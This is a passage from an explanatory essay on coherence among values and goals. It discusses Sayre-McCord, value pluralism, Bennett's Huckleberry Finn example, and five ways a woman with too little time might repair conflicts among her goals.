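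The argument is valid, but a false theory can still be the better guide. Suppose one theory answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right, while another answers only 20 and gets them all right. Someone who uses the second theory still has to act in the other 80 cases, and if she guesses, she will get about 40 of them right, for a total of 60. Sayre-McCord could reply that she can use her judgment instead of guessing, and that the coherent theories now available do much worse than 95 out of 100. He thinks they are plainly inadequate to the complexities of moral life. But the second point applies only to those theories, and a better coherent theory might escape it.

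Sayre-McCord also considers Ronald Dworkin's argument that requiring officials to fit every decision into a coherent theory protects people, because it makes it harder for officials to pass off prejudice as moral insight. Sayre-McCord answers that requiring officials to give consistent principles offers similar protection, and that neither requirement will stop an official who pretends to have changed his mind.

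*Pluralists* hold that there is more than one fundamental value, while *monists* hold that there is only one. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (Blum 2023) sets out the monists' objection that without a single underlying value, people could not rationally weigh one value against another. Isaiah Berlin, a pluralist, accepted that conflicts between fundamental values have no rational solution and saw this as part of being human. Other pluralists, such as Thomas Nagel, think that a person with practical wisdom can see which option is better even though she can't justify her choice any further.

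Ruth Chang gives a more helpful answer. Suppose a philosophy department is choosing between two job candidates. One is highly original but knows little about the history of philosophy. The other is completely unoriginal but has slightly more feeling for history. The department should clearly choose the first, because she has more philosophical talent, which Chang calls a *covering value*. Originality and a feeling for history are both parts of philosophical talent, so the department can compare the candidates without supposing that the two qualities are amounts of some more fundamental thing.

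This shows that a pluralist can settle some conflicts rationally, but the example is easy because one difference is large and the other small. If the second candidate were a brilliant historian, the idea of philosophical talent might not be enough for the department to choose between the candidates. The woman with ten hours might similarly use the idea of a good life to compare her goals. She could conclude that she should miss a rehearsal when her father is in hospital, but she might still be unable to decide how to spend an ordinary Sunday.

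Pluralists also appeal to regret. Blum describes a mayor who decides, correctly, to build a highway through a forest to reduce traffic congestion. It seems rational for her to regret the loss of the forest, and pluralists say this is because the highway does not make up for it. But monists can also explain regret over a right choice. A lifeguard who can save either five swimmers or one should save the five, and he will rightly regret the death of the sixth even if saving lives is all that matters. So regret does not prove that there are several fundamental values, but it does show that a right choice can involve a real loss. If the woman leaves the orchestra and misses it, she has not necessarily chosen badly.

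### Can a cruel person be coherent?

Sayre-McCord notes that a theory could meet all three of his requirements without producing a single moral judgment that anyone finds attractive. A person's values can likewise support one another very well and still be cruel. Suppose a landowner cares only about his family's power. He evicts poor tenants to make room for rich ones, uses the rents to bribe judges, and relies on the judges to approve the evictions.

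One reply is that coherence is necessary for a good value system but not sufficient. This answers the landowner case, but some people would become worse by becoming more coherent. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed such a case in 1974. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has been taught that it is wrong to help a slave escape, but he likes Jim, an escaping slave, and can't bring himself to turn him in. If Huck lost his sympathy for Jim, his attitudes would fit together better and he would be a worse person.

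A defender of the reply can point out that Huck would do best to keep his sympathy and give up his belief about slavery, which would also make him coherent. So the best set of values may still be a coherent one. But Huck can't work out from coherence alone which of the two to give up, and until he finds out, he is better off with the conflict.

Another reply is that a person's values must also cohere with her considered judgments, the moral judgments she makes about particular cases when she is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain. Sayre-McCord describes how philosophers who take this approach keep revising their principles and their considered judgments in light of each other. If the landowner admits on reflection that evicting a sick widow is cruel, his values do not cohere after all.

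This works only if he admits it. If he calmly judges that the widow doesn't matter, adding that judgment to his value system makes it more coherent. Considered judgments might not help Huck either, because when he thinks things over calmly he may repeat what he was taught. One could require that judgments take proper account of the facts, including what slavery is like for Jim. That is a good requirement, but meeting it takes an accurate view of other people's lives, which a person can lack however well her values fit together. The landowner example therefore refutes the claim that coherence is enough to make values good, but not Edvardsson Björnberg's more modest claim that coherence helps people achieve their goals.

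### Five ways to repair a conflict

There are usually several ways to resolve a conflict. The table shows five options for the woman with ten hours, whose three goals need five hours each.

| Repair | What she does | What she keeps | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a goal | Leaves the orchestra | Her training and her time with her father, in full | Playing in an orchestra |
| Weaken some goals | Trains for three hours, sees her father for two and plays for five | Part of her training, part of her time with her father and all her playing | A quick qualification and three hours a week with her father |
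| Rank the goals | Puts her father first, training second and the orchestra third | All three goals, and a rule for each week | The orchestra in most weeks |
| Specify a goal | Plays only in an orchestra that meets outside term, when she has no classes | All three activities over the year | Playing during term, and her present orchestra |
| Widen the options | Works five hours less each week | All three goals in full | Five hours' pay a week |

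Dropping a goal is the simplest repair, and if she still cares about music, she can go back to the orchestra when she has more time.

Weakening goals makes sense only if partial success is worth having. Suppose her course takes 600 hours. At five hours a week she would finish in 120 weeks, but at three she would need 200 and qualify about a year and a half later. That may be acceptable, unless the college requires students to finish within three years.

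Ranking the goals doesn't remove the conflict, but it gives her a way to decide what to do. Edvardsson Björnberg suggests that a goal system could count as coherent if the agent has principles for setting priorities among her goals, even if some of them conflict. In an ordinary week, she would skip the orchestra, just as she would if she had left it. If her father went to stay with her sister for a week, she would train and play, whereas if she had left the orchestra she would have no plan to play. But a strict ranking does not allow trade-offs. She would have to miss the orchestra's only concert of the year if going meant spending four hours with her father that week instead of five.

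Richardson proposes specification. Roughly, a person specifies an end by adding detail, such as when, where or how she will pursue it, so that achieving the more exact version is still a way of achieving the original. For example, playing in a summer orchestra is a way of playing in an orchestra. But adding detail to a fixed target only narrows it, so it can never remove a conflict. The woman had already set a target of playing five hours every week, which a summer orchestra does not meet. She has to return to the less definite goal behind that target and specify it differently.

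However, she could describe almost any retreat as a specification. She might decide, for example, that caring for her father really means telephoning him at Christmas. Richardson tries to prevent this by requiring that her other commitments fit with and support the new version. She should also ask what the new version leaves out. Edvardsson Björnberg mentions that Sweden divided its goal of "a good built environment" into sub-goals on matters such as noise and waste, but left out security and accessibility, which most people also want. If the woman joined her present orchestra mainly to see her friends there, a summer orchestra would leave out most of what she wanted.

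Widening the options preserves all three goals, but it often means giving up something that was not on the list. If she earns £15 an hour after tax, working five hours less a week costs her about £3,900 a year. If she needs that money for the mortgage, she has exchanged one conflict for another. Still, it is worth looking for new options before giving anything up, because some require little sacrifice. She might find an orchestra that rehearses next door to her father's house and save travelling time.

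Some evidence suggests that people who can adjust in this way do better. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* reports a correlation of 0.36 between flexibility in pursuing goals and life satisfaction, based on 17 results from more than 31,000 people. Sun and colleagues found a much weaker correlation, −0.07, between goal conflict and life satisfaction, so how people deal with conflict may matter more than how much of it they have. But flexibility may not cause their satisfaction, since people with money and free time can change their plans more easily and have other reasons to be satisfied.
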